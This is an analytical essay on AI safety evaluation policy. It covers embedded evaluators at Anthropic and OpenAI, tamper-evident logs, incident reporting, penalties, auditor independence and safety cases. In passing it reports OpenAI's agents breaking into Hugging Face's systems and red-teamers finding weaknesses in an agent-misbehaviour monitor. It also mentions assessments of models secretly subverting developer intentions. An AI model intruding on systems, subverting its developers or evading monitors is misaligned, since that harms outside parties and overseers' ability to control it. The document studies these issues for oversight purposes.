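Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to embed evaluators in the company with access comparable to an employee's. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work on these terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

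Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| What the evaluator does or sees | What it may publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow investigations | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| More information | Its findings without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
| Access much like an employee's | The same as with more information | METR |

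METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. That makes it harder for Anthropic to hide a bad finding behind a claim of confidentiality, because readers will know that METR objects.

OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with the outside assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so.

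This condition affects the calculation with the twenty employees, because a remark in an interview raises the expected cost of faking only if somebody can act on it. Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo would have to find the same fact elsewhere or report that OpenAI would not confirm it, which would only hint at the fact. The condition also lowers the cost of honest proof by protecting OpenAI from gossip and mistakes. CNA reports that METR has asked developers in general for private staff interviews, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

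### Promises as signals

A developer's promise to admit evaluators is itself evidence about the developer. In *Decoding Intentions* (Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, October 2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner analysed such promises as costly signals. They took the idea from international relations, where governments try to convince each other of their intentions, and distinguished four ways a signal can be costly. The examples and the last column below apply Sanchirico's question to these four types.

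| Kind of signal | How the sender pays | Example | What it costs a careless developer to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Loses face if it breaks a public promise | A pledge to admit evaluators | Nothing until somebody checks |
| Sunk costs | Spends money it cannot recover | Founding a safety institute | The same as a careful one |
| Installment costs | Goes on paying over time | Years of access for evaluators | More, because the evaluators may find something |
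| Reducible costs | Pays at the start but can earn the money back | Research on safety tools that later help to sell the system | About the same as a careful one |

Imbrie and his co-authors discussed Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released a similar product. Anthropic lost sales by waiting, which suggests that it cared about something besides being first. But a company with an unsafe system would have lost the same sales, so the delay is weak evidence that Claude was safe. Giving evaluators long-term access is better evidence, because a company with something to hide has more to lose by granting it.

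OpenAI's promise shows how little a company can risk by making a pledge. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in September that it would match Anthropic's commitment. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of the four assessors but argued that they have less access than an employee. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord it signed later in September, and did not mention Altman's pledge. It described them as a first phase, so it may still grant fuller access. So far it has faced some criticism for the apparent retreat.

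### Records that nobody can alter later

A developer that has to produce its training logs after something goes wrong has a reason to edit them first. It can make such edits detectable with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file changes the string, and nobody knows how to construct a different file that gives the same string. At the end of each day, the developer sends a regulator the string for that day's logs. The logs stay secret, but if the regulator asks for them years later, it can recompute the string and see whether anyone has changed them.

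This method is almost no burden to an honest developer. A dishonest one has to forge each log on the day the log is made, before knowing which entries will matter. Sanchirico's argument that unpredictable proof discourages early tampering therefore applies. The method also blocks later tampering, which his argument doesn't cover.

The same method can expose a developer that reports only its good results. In the earlier example, a developer with an unsafe system needed about 430 sessions to get twenty clean ones in a row. If it had to register every session before running it, the audience would see all 430. Registration would also expose a company that tests 27 versions of a model and publishes one score.

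Registration can't help if a developer runs its first tests on other machines and registers only the sessions it expects to go well. An evaluator inside the company during the work can notice this, which is one reason to combine the two remedies. Records also omit whatever the developer's monitoring misses. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour by its own AI agents, and had found several new weaknesses.

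### Reports of incidents

Behaviour in real use is the hardest evidence to fake, and incident reports are one way to collect it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May explaining how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

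A reporting duty can discourage a developer from looking for faults, since it has to report whatever it finds. In the earlier example, running a realistic test cost the developer $25 million on average. Skipping it cost only $8 million, which was a 20 percent chance of losing $40 million to an unnoticed fault. Suppose regulators add a penalty *P* when outsiders discover a fault that the developer could have found with the test. The developer runs the test if

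0.2 × ($40 million + *P*) ≥ $25 million

so *P* must be at least $85 million. If outsiders discover only half of such faults, it must be $170 million. A penalty for faults that the developer reports itself would work in the opposite direction, since it would make running the test more expensive.

Investigators may also learn what a developer's earlier tests missed by studying an incident. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR examined the case in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and is investigating similar incidents involving Claude. METR proposes that investigators read transcripts, interview employees and study the training that may have encouraged the behaviour. That would make it harder for a developer to dismiss an incident as an accident.

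### Penalties for false statements, and their ceiling

SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. In the example, staging the demonstration is worth $49 million, so a single penalty would not deter it even if the state caught every false statement.

The EU's fines are larger. A developer that gives the Commission misleading information in response to a request can owe up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million. If the chance of being caught is one in ten, the expected fine is $60 million, which makes honest work more profitable. If the Commission also fined one honest developer in a hundred by mistake, the gap between the expected fines for staged and honest work would fall to $54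 million, which is still enough. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the expected fine is $30 million, and the staged demonstration remains profitable.

A penalty for lying doesn't deter a developer that believes its own false demonstration. The law could instead make developers pay for the harm their systems do, whatever they said beforehand. That works for ordinary harm, but a catastrophe may cost far more than the developer can pay.

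Suppose an unsafe system has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and safety work costing $1 billion would cut the chance to 0.1 percent. The work would save society $9 billion on average. But a developer with only $50 billion can't pay more than that. The work lowers its expected payment from $500 million to $50 million, a saving of $450 million, which is less than the work costs, so it skips the work. Raising the damages to $10 trillion would change nothing, because the developer would still lose only $50 billion. Courts may be unable to collect even that much, since a catastrophe could destroy most of the company's value.

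In Sanchirico's terms, the developer's assets limit the fine. The regulator is less constrained if it acts before the harm, because it can withhold permission for a release without having to collect anything. But a developer that successfully fakes a safety demonstration then gets that permission, so faking has to cost more than the release is worth to the developer.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

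In September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: the company's own controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method. Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it also creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Illinois's SB 315, a bill that Anthropic backed, provides for audits from 2028.

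An auditor's report is useful only if a favourable one is harder to get when the system is unsafe. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who is qualified to assess a company or what independence requires. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the definitions are still missing, so a developer can look for the assessor most likely to give a favourable report.

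An auditor also loses more when outsiders expose a false report if it has more clients. Suppose every client pays the same fee. An auditor that refuses to sign a false report loses that client, while one that signs and gets caught loses them all. An auditor with twenty clients therefore gains by signing only if the chance of exposure is below 5 percent. If its only clients are the six signatories of the accord, it gains whenever the chance is below about 17 percent, and if it has one client, it gains unless exposure is certain. Since few companies build the most capable systems, auditors who specialise in those systems will depend heavily on each client.

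Accenture, a large consulting company, has many other clients, so a scandal would cost it much more than one contract. But it also has close ties to Anthropic, the company it will examine. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named it as the first embedded evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, though it said the long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. It also acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

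On the day of that announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on evaluator independence, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. They asked that AI companies not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that its pay never depend on its findings. Accenture uses Claude, which makes the condition about other business hard for it to meet.

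Paying auditors from a common pool would raise the cost of faking but not of honest proof, because somebody has to pay the fee anyway. The developer could no longer threaten to take its money elsewhere, and a regulator could also assign auditors instead of letting developers choose. METR already declines payment for its evaluations, although it acknowledges that companies give it access and free use of their models. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, have still questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

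### Who has to prove what

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should also be able to explain, before developing or deploying a system, why they consider it safe enough. OpenAI took up the idea in September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

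In its assessment, for example, Apollo will check four claims about subversion, meaning a model secretly working against its developer's intentions. The claims are that training gave models no incentive for it, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it inside the company, and that their reasoning would reveal it. A developer with an unsafe model would find some of these claims much easier to fake than others. A log of internal use, for instance, is harder to forge than a good test result.

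A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. Sanchirico's 2008 result supports putting it on a challenger, who would have to prove that the system is unsafe, but the result holds only if the challenger can fight back. The people whom an AI system might harm usually can't, like the future patients in drug approval. The most likely challenger is a nonprofit with a small budget.

The formula for the contest between the driver and the pedestrian can show what difference this makes. The developer takes the driver's place and the challenger the pedestrian's, so a smaller *b* puts a heavier burden on the developer. Let the release be worth *V* = $500 million. A unit of evidence costs the developer *c*, which is $1 million if its system is safe and $2 million if not. The challenger has $1 million, enough for one unit (*y* = 1), and always spends it. If the developer buys the amount of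 evidence that suits it best, it keeps

(√*V* − √(*cy*/*b*))²

| *b* | What a safe developer keeps | What an unsafe developer keeps | Gain from safety | Safe developer's chance of approval | Unsafe developer's chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $486 million | $480 million | $6 million | 99% | 98% |
| 1 | $456 million | $439 million | $18 million | 96% | 94% |
| 1/20 | $320 million | $257 million | $63 million | 80% | 72% |

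If safety work costs $50 million, the developer does it only in the last row, where it bears a heavy burden of proof. Favouring the driver worked in the earlier contest largely because the pedestrian spent less against a careful driver than against a careless one. Here the challenger spends the same against every developer, so a developer can overwhelm it with evidence whether or not its system is safe. A heavy burden forces the developer to buy much more evidence, which makes the difference in cost between a real and a staged demonstration matter more.

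The last row would satisfy a regulator who only wants to influence how developers build their systems, but it is much less satisfactory for one who has to decide whether to approve a finished system. A developer for whom safety work costs more than $63 million will skip it, and its unsafe system will still win approval 72 percent of the time. When a mistake could be very harmful, the regulator therefore needs a demonstration that an unsafe developer can't afford to fake, and should refuse the release without one.

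No US authority can do this for AI systems in general. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei wants one to have that power. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would have to test models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government agency could block or withdraw a model. He compares this to aircraft, which have to pass technical inspections before they fly. In the EU, the burden is divided. The developer has to supply information and access, and the Commission has to establish that the developer has broken the rules before it can impose a fine.

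Slow official procedures are a drawback of any approval system. Amodei complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far more slowly than AI. If an agency took two years to revise a required test, developers might learn to stage it after six months. A law can avoid this by specifying who has to prove safety and letting evaluators change the tests.

### Small developers

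Costly proof may favour large companies. A $20 million demonstration costs 4 percent of the value of a $500 million release, but 80 percent of the value of a $25 million one. A small developer with a safe system might stay out of the market, while a large one with an unsafe system could afford both the proof and lawyers. Desai warns that smaller firms may not be able to afford assurance at all.

Legislators in California and New York tried to avoid this by applying the main duties only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. According to Lawfare, startups dispute that these thresholds spare them. One reason could be that large customers pass the same demands on to their suppliers. The companies that signed the White House accord will also write the standards together and have little reason to make them easy for smaller rivals to meet.

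Sanchirico's model gives a partial answer, because the proof has to grow with what the developer could gain by lying. Suppose faking a demonstration always costs ten times as much as giving it honestly. To keep unsafe developers from applying, a regulator needs a demonstration that costs an honest developer just over $50 million for a release worth $500 million, or just over $2.5 million for one worth $25 million. In both cases, the honest developer spends about a tenth of what it stands to earn. A single fixed demonstration would be too cheap for the large release or too expensive for the small one.

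This scaling is harder to apply to a startup, whose founders may value a release far above its first year's revenue because investors are watching. A regulator who judged the stake by revenue would ask for too little proof. The harm a system can do also doesn't depend on the size of its developer, so a small company with a dangerous model may need as much scrutiny as a large one. If the company can't afford this scrutiny, the public could pay the evaluator's fee, as Anthropic suggests for the long term, but the company would still have to pay for the safety work.
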